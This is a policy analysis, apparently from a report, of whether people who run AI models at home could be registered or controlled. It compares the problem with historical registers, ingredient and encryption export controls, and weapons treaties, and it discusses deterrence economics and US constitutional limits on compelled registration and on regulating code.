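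About 1,600 such guns turned up in criminal investigations in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to Supreme Court figures reported by Law & Crime. ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment, Volume IV* puts the rise between 2017 and 2023 at almost 1,600%, which implies about 27,000 in 2023. The number grew about twelvefold in the first four years and by roughly 40% in the next two. The 2022 rule may not explain the slowdown, because rapid growth from a small base usually slows, and some of the earlier rise may reflect police getting better at recognising and reporting these guns. Everytown (2026), a group that campaigns for gun control, calculates from ATF's data that they made up 4% of the crime guns that police recovered and traced from 2017 to 2023.

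Gun makers, gunsmiths and others challenged the rule before it took effect, and two lower courts agreed that it went beyond the Gun Control Act. The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two on 26 March 2025. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that people can call an unfinished object a weapon if its intended function is obvious. He added that at least some kits are about as easy to finish as a starter gun is to convert, and the Act expressly covers starter guns. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that a kit is not a weapon and that an object someone could convert into a frame is not a frame.

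The majority rejected only the claim that the rule was invalid in every application, so the maker of a particular kit can still argue that the law doesn't cover its product. The rule may also change. ATF was still reviewing it in 2026 but had not proposed a replacement. The 2022 rule also requires dealers to keep their records indefinitely, and ATF has separately proposed a fixed period of 20 or 30 years, according to a law firm's alert, *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*.

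### When the registers helped

Authorities can get useful records of drones and firearms without relying on every owner to come forward, because drone makers build in a broadcast that identifies the drone and gun dealers record each sale. It is much harder when users have to identify themselves each time, as with CB radio, especially if they plan to break the rules. Mexico's 2009 phone register let people send in their own details by text message. It collected millions of entries, but officials could not tell which were false.

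Compliance also depends on what owners gain from registering. A Mexican phone owner who registers keeps a working line, and an amateur radio operator who passes the test gains access to frequencies. CB users gained little from a licence except avoiding the risk of a fine. The table compares the five devices with an AI model run on a home computer.

| Device | What an outsider can notice | Who makes the record | What the owner gains by complying |
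|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | The typed page | The police, if the owner comes forward | Lawful possession |
| CB radio | A signal while someone transmits | The FCC, if the owner applies | Lawful use, but liability to fines |
| Prepaid phone line | Activity on the operator's network | The operator, in the current scheme | A line that keeps working |
| Drone | The aircraft and its broadcast | The FAA, if the owner registers | Lawful flight |
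| Home-assembled firearm | Little before police recover it | The kit seller, or a dealer who later acquires the gun | Lawful purchase of a kit |
| AI model on a home computer | Nothing while it runs offline | Nobody at present | Nothing |

Using a CB radio, phone or drone exposes it to some extent, because the radio must transmit, the phone must connect to a network, and the drone must leave the ground. Typewriters and home-assembled firearms are closer to AI models because their owners can keep them out of sight indoors. Both can still leave evidence after use, a typed page in one case and often a recovered gun in the other. An email written with a model may leave an investigator much less evidence.

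### Why a file is harder to register

The firearm kit is the easiest of the five to compare with a downloaded model, because it lets people make at home something that used to come from a factory with a serial number. But a company has to make and deliver a separate kit for each customer, and an authority can require a serial number on every one, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model only has to supply one person, who can pass the file on to others.

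A serial number works because it belongs to one object. If a publisher put a registration number in a model's file, every copy would carry the same number. An investigator could use it to identify the model, but not the person who held that copy. The publisher could give each person who downloads the model a different number, as a dealer does with guns, but that number would identify the holder only until somebody shared the file. A holder could also remove the number, or fine-tune the model into a new version that the publisher had never seen.

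When a registered CB set or drone gets a new owner, the register lists the wrong person until someone updates it. The previous owner no longer has the device, so the register contains only one error per device. Someone who passes on an AI model keeps a copy, so the original entry remains correct but the new holder is missing from the register.

Device registers also benefit from old devices going out of use. The FCC expected CB sets with automatic identification to replace older ones within six to eight years, and the FAA can count on drones crashing or wearing out. A model's file doesn't wear out. People may switch to newer models because they are better, which would gradually bring more users under whatever rules apply to new releases. But anyone who prefers an old model can keep it, and people who want to avoid the rules have a good reason to.

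Finally, an authority has less to withhold from someone who refuses to register a model file. Mexico can enforce phone registration by having operators suspend unregistered lines, because a phone is useless for most purposes without the network, but a model on a laptop keeps working even if every company that helped make or distribute it withdraws its service.

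## What happened when governments controlled ingredients, software and weapons programmes?

A government that can't detect an activity may still be able to control something the activity depends on. American police could not easily find the kitchens and sheds where people made methamphetamine, so lawmakers limited sales of the cold medicine used to make it. Officials could not see who used encryption software, so they required companies to get a licence to export it. Most states have also promised to give up chemical and biological weapons, which a government can develop in an ordinary-looking factory or laboratory. The three efforts had very different results.

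### Cold medicine and methamphetamine

People can make methamphetamine, an illegal stimulant, with simple equipment, but most recipes need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. Unlike the other chemicals, these two are hard to replace, because only large plants can run the complex industrial process that makes them. These plants give the authorities a control point, meaning a person, firm or place that many users must go through and that an authority can oversee.

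Congress first used this control point in 1988, with a law that covered bulk powder but not tablets. It restricted ephedrine tablets in 1993. In 1996 it restricted larger sales of other products but exempted medicine in blister packs, and it kept that exemption when it tightened the limits in 2000. According to *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013), producers responded to each law by switching to whatever was still unregulated. Eventually they were buying packets of cold medicine in shops.

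Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted these sales. They limited how much each customer could buy, usually to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days, and made shops keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required buyers to show identification, and 24 made shops keep a log of purchasers. The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 applied similar rules nationwide. Its sales limits began in April 2006, and its rules on identification, storage and logs followed in September.

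Dobkin and colleagues used the different starting dates to estimate what the laws achieved. They counted the labs that police found in each state each month from January 2002 to March 2008, and fitted an equation of this form:

labs found = state effect + month effect + b × (law in force)

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected every state at once. The number b is then the average change in a state after its law began. A simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the laws' effect, because the national number was already falling before most states acted.

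Police found about five fewer labs a month in a state after its law began, a fall of 36% against an average of 13.9. Dobkin and colleagues gave the same figure in the 2014 journal version of the study. Labs that could make less than two ounces at a time fell by 32%, and those that could make two to eight ounces by 54%. Larger labs fell by 22%, but that could be due to chance. Together the losses came to about 26% of a state's production capacity.

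Police don't find every lab, so a change in police work could distort these figures. Some departments reportedly used the logs to visit people whose names appeared often, which would have made each remaining lab easier to find. If the laws halved the number of labs but raised the chance of finding each one by 10%, police would find 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 times as many as before, a fall of 45% instead of the true 50%. The 36% figure is therefore, if anything, slightly too low.

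Even so, Dobkin and colleagues found no sign that people used less of the drug. Their estimates of the change in price ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89 a gram, compared with an average price of $49, and purity rose slightly if it changed at all. The share of workers who tested positive for amphetamines hardly changed, and the estimate was precise enough to make a fall of 10% or more unlikely. The workplace data stop in April 2006, so they show little about the states that acted last. Hospital tests and drug arrests also showed no clear change, though those estimates were less precise.

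The likely explanation is that other producers filled the gap. The Drug Enforcement Administration estimated that small labs, those with a capacity below 10 pounds, supplied only 35% of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004. By one estimate, the share from large labs, which were mainly in Mexico, fell from 80% to 65% just before the state laws and returned to 80% afterwards. Between 2004 and 2006, the amount of methamphetamine seized at the south-western border rose by 19%, and the number of labs seized in Mexico rose by 35%.

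Closing small labs was worthwhile in itself, because they can catch fire and they produce toxic waste. But part of this gain was temporary. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access* (2013) reports that lab incidents fell steeply and then began rising again, partly because of "smurfing", in which several people each buy a small legal amount and pool it. The medicine can therefore end up in a lab even if every purchase is legal and truthfully logged by the pharmacy. Mexico's restrictions on importing the ingredients, in 2008 and 2009, also pushed some production back into the United States. They do not seem to have made the drug scarce. Reason's *Congress Restricted Access to Allergy Pills*, a piece hostile to the controls, cites a federal assessment that methamphetamine had reached its highest purity and lowest price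 since 2005.

An earlier effort had a much larger effect. In mid-1995 the federal government disrupted the supply of ingredients before they reached producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the price of methamphetamine tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved. These effects were temporary too, but they suggest that acting against a few large suppliers is more effective than recording many small purchases. Surprise probably also helped. Controls on drug ingredients have a mixed record overall. In 26 studies published between 2003 and 2023, 14 of the 37 interventions were effective.

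Running a downloaded AI model doesn't use up any ingredient, so there are no repeat purchases for a shop to log. The nearest equivalent is the computer, which people buy once and also use for other things.

### Export licences for encryption

Encryption turns a message into something unreadable without the right key. Vermeer recounts that it was almost entirely a government activity in the United States until the 1970s. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that this would make its work harder. It tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding the research, and warned an engineers' association that a symposium on cryptography would break the arms export rules. Congress held hearings, and in 1979 the NSA began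 talks with academics that led to an agreement on limited security reviews of research.

Before 1996, however, the US Munitions List covered encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, so exporters needed permission under the same rules as arms dealers. A key of n bits is one of 2^n possible numbers, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The table shows how long a machine that tries a billion keys a second would take to try every key.

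| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |

An intelligence agency with many such machines could therefore read messages protected by a 40-bit key, and eventually a 56-bit key, but not a 128-bit one.

The government's compromise was key escrow, in which someone keeps a spare key so that officials with legal authority can read the messages. In the original proposal, government agencies would have held the keys. Later versions, called key recovery, let others hold them. In late 1996 the government moved most licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department and let companies export products with key recovery, at any strength, after a single review. For two years, companies could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they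 submitted a plan to develop products that had it.

The bargain gave foreign competitors a sales argument. In 1998 a committee that advised the Commerce Department complained that foreign customers were hearing, often from their own governments, that all American encryption had a back door for US officials. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) quotes this complaint and counts 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong methods with keys longer than 56 bits. One German company, Brokat, had won half of Europe's internet banking market by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers.

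The survey's funders included Americans for Computer Privacy, which lobbied against the controls. The number of products is also weak evidence of how many people use them. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products might be weaker than advertised. If most people used whatever encryption came with their American software, controls on a few companies could keep most of the world's messages readable even though hundreds of alternatives existed.

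In its *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, the Bureau of Export Administration defended the controls on encryption, arguing that a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography and that the other countries able to make it mostly shared American security concerns. A 1996 presidential order had already freed officials from having to relax a control because foreign sellers offered comparable products. But the bureau, which issued the licences, conceded that software sent over the internet was hard to detect, and that enforcement was harder for open-source encryption, whose code anyone can read and copy, than for proprietary products. A company that commented on the rules called the control unenforceable for online sales because sellers couldn't verify who the buyer was.

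In 2000 the United States replaced most of its licensing of encryption exports with something closer to what AI rules call registration, in which companies describe a product and, in many cases, report their exports afterwards. A National Research Council committee had concluded in 1996 that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Businesses also needed encryption for online commerce, and court rulings on code as speech had weakened the controls. From January 2000 companies could export encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a technical review, and could sell retail products to foreign governments too. From October they could ship to the European Union and eight other countries as soon as they had notified the Bureau of Export Administration. Exports to embargoed countries were still banned.

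In fiscal year 2000 the bureau approved 842 licence applications, denied nine and returned 243 without a decision. So few refusals could mean that licensing seldom stopped anyone, or that companies didn't apply for sales they expected the bureau to refuse.

Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users, who probably worried the security agencies most, could still get it. He also says the controls cost American companies sales and slowed the adoption of encryption at home. Some technical standards kept a weak "export-grade" option, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security holes that resulted from it.

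The idea of guaranteed official access returned in the 2010s, when police forces complained that they could no longer read suspects' messages. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the 1999 count and found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source. Schneier and colleagues argued that if a law put back doors into American products, criminals would switch to foreign ones. They accepted that the law would catch criminals too careless or lazy to switch, but expected those people to make other mistakes anyway.

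This total doesn't show that the foreign market shrank after 1999. Schneier and colleagues gathered products largely from readers of Schneier's blog, online lists and app stores, and they call both surveys' totals lower bounds. They also judged foreign products to be as good as American ones from marketing material, which is weak evidence. Their most useful example for AI is TrueCrypt, a free program whose anonymous developers abandoned it in 2014. Others continued it in at least three versions, from France, Germany and Tanzania, so a government that had persuaded the original developers to stop would have achieved very little.

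As with TrueCrypt, users can keep and modify open-weight models after the developer loses interest. But a few programmers can write an encryption program from published mathematics, whereas a new frontier model takes a great deal of computing. AI therefore has fewer original suppliers, and a government could reach them before they publish the weights.

### Why physical things are easier to govern

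Vermeer compares encryption with nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering, and concludes that effective governance usually depends on physical things. Governments tried to protect the scientific secrets behind nuclear weapons, but they could not recover a secret once it leaked, and other countries could rediscover it through their own research. They had more success monitoring nuclear material, weapons tests and missiles. Stealing uranium reduces the owner's stock, which copying a formula does not, and the thief needs more uranium for each additional bomb.

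Even software needs machines to run on, and Vermeer notes that governments gained some control over the internet through its physical equipment. He doubts the same approach would work for dangerous AI that people can create on general-purpose computers. He also warns against any policy that depends heavily on controlling who has a model's weights.

Vermeer's preferred model for accessible but dangerous AI is genetic engineering. In the early 1970s, scientists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. Researchers everywhere observed the pause. But they belonged to a small community with similar views of the risk, and worked in laboratories with physical materials that institutions could oversee.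 Neither is true of people who run models at home. Even in genetics, a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had created gene-edited babies, in breach of Chinese regulations, and other researchers had known about the work without stopping it.

Vermeer offers another explanation for the failure of encryption controls. He thinks they worked at first because the NSA had won academics' agreement, and failed when officials stopped consulting companies whose interests had changed. Software was no more physical in 1979 than in 1999, so the lack of a physical object can't fully explain the failure. But commercial demand for encryption was also much lower in 1979, and restrictions are easier to agree on when they cost hardly anyone money.

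### Chemical and biological weapons

A weapons programme is physical, but a state can disguise it as civilian work. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 deals with this by requiring states to declare their weapons and certain quantities of relevant chemicals, and to admit inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no verification system.

Declared quantities help because inspectors can check them, for example by comparing a plant's stocks with its records. Quantities are much less informative in biology. Someone can grow a large stock of a microbe from a tiny sample. A laboratory may also hold the same organism to develop a vaccine or a weapon, so an inspector could count every vial correctly and still learn little about the laboratory's purpose.

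Vaynman and Volpe (2023), two political scientists, argue more broadly that two properties of a technology help explain why states manage to control some weapons and not others. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. If the uses look alike, states need more intrusive inspections to detect cheating. The second property is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is. If it is widely used, inspectors checking one weapon may learn about many other weapons and commercial secrets, so states are less willing to let them in.

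They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: agreements with few obstacles | Warships between the world wars: agreements that relied on each side's own intelligence |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Nuclear technology: agreement with intensive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s: no agreement |

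Negotiations over anti-satellite weapons show how the two problems combine. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. The Soviet Union therefore wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but the Reagan administration feared that they would reveal too much about other military and civilian systems. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

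Missiles provide the best evidence that these properties matter, because the properties of missiles changed over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a missile freeze, partly because space rockets and nuclear missiles used similar boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened underground silos and launching larger space rockets from well-known sites. American analysts could tell the two apart from a distance, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Satellite surveillance had improved too, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that stressed the differences between the missiles and the space rockets.

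The two weapons conventions fit the theory less well. Vaynman and Volpe put modern biotechnology in the hardest category, the "dead zone", and chemical technology outside it. Yet they describe both kinds of weapon as confined to specialised military units and both civilian industries as widespread, so placing the two technologies in different categories takes some judgement. They also expected no agreements in the dead zone, but the Biological Weapons Convention is one. They count it as support for the theory because verification problems made it flawed, but a theory is harder to refute if both a missing treaty and a weak one confirm it. Chemical companies did behave as the theory suggests, pressing for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

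### Testing the argument on AI

A language model falls in the dead zone. A general-purpose model looks the same whether a hospital or an army owns it, developers can train it the same way for both, and its owner may be able to convert it to another use by typing a new instruction. It also costs almost nothing to copy and has uses throughout the economy. Vaynman and Volpe expect international controls on military AI to fail for these reasons. Inspectors would need access to the inner workings of AI systems to verify compliance, and states would refuse because that access could reveal secrets about other weapons and products.

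This prediction calls for caution because it extends the theory to a kind of technology that Vaynman and Volpe did not test. They describe AI as an "enabling technology", and their 24 cases exclude technologies that only support or improve weapons, including microprocessors and cryptography. They say that including such technologies would have made the theory appear better supported, since no agreement limits them, but that states had little to gain from limiting them.

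The theory also concerns rival states, while most AI rules now in force apply to companies or people on a government's own territory. Disclosure is less of a problem there, because a government can compel its own companies to hand over records, and a company has less to fear from its regulator than a state has from an enemy's inspectors. Detection is no easier for privately run models, and may be harder, because a treaty inspector has to watch a limited number of governments, while a domestic regulator would have to watch everyone with a suitable computer.

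Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when states can't verify who has a technology, they should regulate what people do with it. Observers then need to see only the effects of its use. They acknowledge the drawback that nobody can respond until the damage is done. Incident reporting has the same advantage and drawback.

### Nine cases compared

The table compares these cases with the five devices discussed earlier. The entries for suppliers and substitutes are rough judgements, because few of the sources include counts of either.

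| Case | Suppliers | Physical or copyable | Visible in use? | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriters, Romania | Few makers | Physical | Only the typed page | Handwriting, an unregistered machine | Effect on leaflets unknown |
| CB radio, United States | Many sellers | Physical | Yes, while transmitting | An unlicensed set | Widespread violations; individual licences abolished |
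| Prepaid phone lines, Mexico | Few operators | Physical SIM card | Yes, to the operator | A line in someone else's name | First register repealed; second incomplete |
| Consumer drones, United States | Few large makers | Physical | Yes | Older or altered drones | Working register; police slow to get access |
| Home-assembled firearms, United States | Many kit sellers | Physical | Rarely, before a crime | Other untraceable guns | Kits covered by the rule now need serial numbers; effect unclear |
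| Pseudoephedrine, United States | Few makers, many shops | Physical | Purchases yes, labs rarely | Imported methamphetamine | 36% fewer labs found; no measurable fall in use |
| Encryption, United States | Hundreds, in dozens of countries | Copyable | Messages yes, their contents no | Foreign and free products | Spread probably slowed; most licensing dropped |
| Chemical weapons | States, with a large civilian industry | Physical | Yes, if a state uses them | Other weapons | Declarations and inspections |
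| Biological weapons | States, with many civilian laboratories | Physical, but able to multiply | Not always | Other weapons | Ban without verification |

Controls seem to work best when a physical item passes through a few suppliers and its users can't easily replace it. The 1995 action against methamphetamine ingredients met those conditions for a while, but the retail limits of 2004 to 2006 did not, because users could turn to imported drugs. Being able to observe violations helps less on its own. CB users broadcast theirs, and the authorities still couldn't keep up. An open-weight model on a home computer meets none of the supply conditions, and its use is hard to observe. A rule that tried to control individual copies would therefore probably have the same effect as the encryption controls, inconveniencing law-abiding companies and slowing casual users without stopping determined ones.

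Nine cases can't prove this. They were chosen because they resemble the AI problem or are well documented, and a quiet success might have attracted less attention than a public failure. Vermeer similarly chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. Whether a policy succeeded also depends on its goal. The pseudoephedrine laws closed dangerous labs but didn't reduce drug use.

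A more serious weakness is that encryption is the only fully copyable technology in the table. It also had hundreds of suppliers and strong commercial demand, and the industry had lost trust in the government. Any of these might have defeated the controls on its own. A copyable technology with only a few suppliers would be a better test. Frontier models whose developers keep the weights private fit that description, but the laws covering them are too new to have a track record.

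## Who would comply, and what may the law compel?

A register of people who run AI at home would depend mainly on those people coming forward. Whether they do depends on the burden of registering and the risk of not registering. A government can increase that risk with searches and fines, but American courts have limited its power to force people to register and to require a licence to publish software.

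### The decision to register

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, applied the economics of ordinary choices to breaking the law. In this model, a person commits an offence if they expect to be better off than they would be by spending their time and money in other ways. The offence here is failing to register, and what the offender gains is the cost of registering. If people care only about the average amount of money they stand to lose, they register when

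cost of registering < chance of being caught × fine.

Suppose registering costs $200 in fees and time, and the fine for not registering is $10,000. Registering is then the less expensive choice only if the chance of being caught exceeds 200 ÷ 10,000, or 2%. If a million people ignored the duty, the authority would have to catch more than 20,000 of them, and it is hard to see how it could find that many people who run models offline.

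Many people would register even if they could gain by not registering. Becker's model of crime allows for this because it lets willingness to break the law vary from person to person. If the form is short and free, ordinary respect for the law may be enough to get them to comply.

Registering costs someone planning a crime more, because being on the list may help the police. Suppose a conviction would cost a fraudster the equivalent of $500,000 in lost earnings and freedom, and registering raises the chance of conviction by one percentage point. That adds $5,000 to the $200 cost of registering, so the fraudster will register only if the chance of a $10,000 fine exceeds 5,200 ÷ 10,000, or 52%. If registering raised the chance of conviction by two points, it would cost $10,200, which is more than the fine, and the fraudster would not register even if detection were certain. A duty just strong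 enough to persuade harmless users to register can therefore be far too weak to persuade malicious ones.

### Larger fines

A legislature that can't improve detection might raise the fine instead. If the chance of being caught is one in 10,000, the fine would have to exceed $2 million to make a $200 registration worthwhile.

In Becker's theory, if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and punish those few very severely. Halving the chance of conviction and doubling the penalty leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves money on police and courts. The case for this policy is even stronger if offenders dislike risk.

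However, Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes, including robbery and car theft, which found that the chance of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of the punishment did. In his model, this means that offenders prefer risk, so replacing detection with larger penalties would lead to more crime. But these studies date from the 1960s, and the behaviour of people who commit serious crimes is a poor guide to whether hobbyists will comply with registration and reporting rules.

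There are better reasons to doubt that a large fine can replace detection. Most people could not pay $2 million, and raising a fine beyond what they can pay adds no further threat. The government could imprison them instead, but prison is expensive because it requires guards and buildings. A fine costs society little, as Becker notes, because somebody else receives the money. Prosecutors and juries may also be reluctant to ruin someone over a missing form, much as the FCC was reluctant to see most CB violators prosecuted. If the penalty for not registering came close to the penalty for fraud, an unregistered user would also have less to lose by committing fraud.

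### Who ends up on the list

Suppose that 1,000,000 people run AI models at home and 100 of them are malicious. If 60% of the harmless users and 5% of the malicious ones register, the register would list 599,940 harmless people and 5 malicious ones, or about 1 malicious user in 120,000. Of the 400,055 people who don't register, 95 would be malicious, or about 1 in 4,200.

Before the register existed, 1 user in 10,000 was malicious. Someone who hasn't registered is therefore a little more than twice as likely to be malicious as the average user. This supports Hadfield and colleagues' argument that people who evade an easy requirement mark themselves out, but the effect is small because so many harmless people also fail to register. The table shows what happens if more harmless users register while the share of malicious users who register stays at 5%.

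| Harmless users who register | Malicious users on the list | Malicious users off the list |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 90% | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 99% | 1 in 198,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 12 |

If 99.9% of users registered, being unregistered would be a strong warning sign. But Mexico's phone registers fell far short of that rate, and the police would still have to find the unregistered users. Nobody has a list of everyone who runs models at home, so the police couldn't identify them by checking who is missing from the register.

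The result also depends on the 5% figure, which could be wrong. The FCC estimated that about two-thirds of serious CB violators had licences. If 67 of the 100 malicious AI users registered, registered users would be slightly more likely to be malicious than unregistered ones (about 1 in 9,000, compared with about 1 in 12,000). Malicious AI users seem less likely to register than CB violators were, because most CB violators risked a small fine, while someone planning a serious fraud has more reason to stay off a government list.

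### Uses for a list of mostly harmless people

A register that misses nearly every criminal can still be useful, especially for preventing accidents. If researchers discovered that a popular model gave dangerous advice about mixing medicines, the authority could warn registered users, who might otherwise never hear about it. A voluntary mailing list would do much the same, though fewer people might join.

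The register would also make accident reports easier to interpret. Three hundred reports about a model would be alarming if 3,000 people used it, but much less so if 300,000 did. Registered users might be more careful than others, so their accident rate could understate the rate among all users. Download counts would give a rougher estimate of how many people use a model, but they wouldn't require naming anyone.

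Tracing is a weaker reason for a register. If investigators worked out that a rare model had written a set of scam emails, the register might list 200 names to check. For a popular model, it might list hundreds of thousands. The sender has probably not registered in either case.

Finally, a registration rule would give prosecutors an offence that is easy to prove. If the police found an unregistered model on a suspect's laptop but couldn't prove that the suspect had used it for fraud, prosecutors could still charge the suspect with failing to register. American prosecutors once used a firearms register in much this way, until the Supreme Court stopped them.

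### Registration as a confession

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Haynes v. United States* (1968). The National Firearms Act taxed and controlled weapons that Congress associated with gangsters, such as machine guns, silencers and short-barrelled shotguns. Anyone who possessed one had to register it, unless they had made or acquired it in compliance with the Act's other rules. The duty therefore fell mainly on people who had already broken the law. They had to tell the government their name and address, where they kept the weapon, and whether they had been convicted of a serious crime.

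Prosecutors charged Haynes with possessing an unregistered firearm. He argued that the charge violated the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from forcing people to incriminate themselves. The government replied that his offence was accepting a weapon that no earlier owner had registered, so his own failure to register was irrelevant. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument and reversed his conviction. It found that the duty to register targeted a group "inherently suspect of criminal activities" and that complying greatly increased a person's risk of prosecution. Claiming the privilege against self-incrimination was therefore a full defence to a charge of either failing to register or possessing an unregistered firearm.

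The Court did not strike down the register itself, because some people, such as someone who had found a lost gun, could register without confessing to anything. It said that Congress could still regulate firearms by other means. But it declined to save the existing law by restricting how officials could use the information, as the government had suggested.

Haynes was one of several such cases. On the same day, in Marchetti v. United States, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the privilege barred prosecuting a gambler for violating a law that required people in the gambling business to register and pay a tax. Three years earlier, in Albertson v. SACB, it had considered a law that required members of the Communist Party to register. That law included some immunity from prosecution, but the Court found the protection inadequate because investigators could still use the form as a lead.

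Congress rewrote the firearms law later in 1968. Government counsel told the U.S. Supreme Court that it was responding to violence that year and to the more than 130,000 people whom gunmen had victimised in 1967. The amended Act made three main changes:

- Only people who lawfully make or import a weapon register it. Someone who receives one can't register it, and the person handing it over must first apply for approval and identify the recipient.
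- Prosecutors can't use the information as evidence of a crime committed before or at the time of filing.
- The officials who keep the records do not share them with other agencies.

In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld this version in a case against people charged with possessing unregistered hand grenades. A charge of possessing something unregistered can therefore stand, as long as complying with the rule doesn't amount to a confession. However, this limit gives the police less than they might have wanted from a register.

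The justices also held that prosecutors did not have to prove a specific intent to break the law. Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Freed* explains that the Court had allowed ignorance of the law as a defence in limited circumstances in Lambert v. California (1957), but refused to extend this to unregistered grenades. An AI user might have a better argument, because someone who downloads a writing assistant may not know that a duty exists, whereas a grenade owner should expect regulation.

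### The same limits applied to AI

These rulings would probably not prevent a government from requiring everyone who runs a capable model to register. Most of those people would be doing nothing illegal, so the register would be more like the general regulatory programmes that the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished from the one in Haynes. A duty on AI companies is even safer legally, because the privilege against self-incrimination does not protect corporations.

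Legislators run into difficulty when they try to target dangerous users specifically. Suppose a state banned models fine-tuned to write malicious software, and then required anyone with such a model to register it. Registering would be close to admitting a crime, and under Haynes a person who refused would probably have a defence. Legislators can avoid this by requiring harmless users to register too, but then almost nobody on the list would be malicious, as in the invented example.

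Another way to avoid self-incrimination is to put the duty to register on suppliers, as the firearms amendment did. A developer could register a model before publishing it without incriminating itself or its users. But the amended Act also required approval for every later transfer, a requirement that would be very hard to apply to a model file.

### Computer code as speech

Rules for publishers face a different constitutional problem, because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech. When the United States still required licences to export encryption, two appeals courts considered how the amendment applied to software, but neither settled the matter.

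The first case concerned Daniel Bernstein, who developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student. He described it in a paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, it said he needed an export licence, though it later exempted the paper. Posting code on the internet counted as exporting it unless the person posting it took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it.

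In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein. They compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations, and concluded that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had no firm deadline once they had referred an application to the President, and no court could review their final decision.

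The judges stressed that the ruling was narrow. "We do not hold that all software is expressive", they wrote, and they gave no opinion on object code, the version of a program that a computer runs directly. Judge Nelson, dissenting, accepted that academics sometimes use source code to exchange ideas, but argued that most people want encryption code for what it does, so exporting it was more like supplying a tool than making a speech. Judge Bright, who had joined the majority, acknowledged that Nelson's view had some validity and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

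The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, and IT Law Wiki's entry on the case lists the 1999 opinion as withdrawn. The opinion's reasoning may still persuade other judges, but they don't have to follow it.

The second case began when Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he could export a printed book chapter containing such code without a licence but might need one for an electronic copy. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, an appeals court in the Midwest, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can.

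But the Sixth Circuit also held that judges should consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. National security can outweigh the interest in free speech, but the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it directly and materially. The court did not decide whether the export rules met this test. The Commerce Department had just relaxed them, so the court sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new version.

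### Open questions about model weights

No court appears to have decided whether publishing a model's weights is speech. Unlike source code, which a person writes for others to read, weights are billions of numbers produced by training that nobody can read as an argument or a set of instructions. In that respect they are closer to object code, which the Ninth Circuit did not rule on. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them and check their results, and the judges protected Bernstein's code partly because it served the same purpose. A court might protect a researcher who publishes weights with a scientific paper and take a different view of a company that distributes them as a product.

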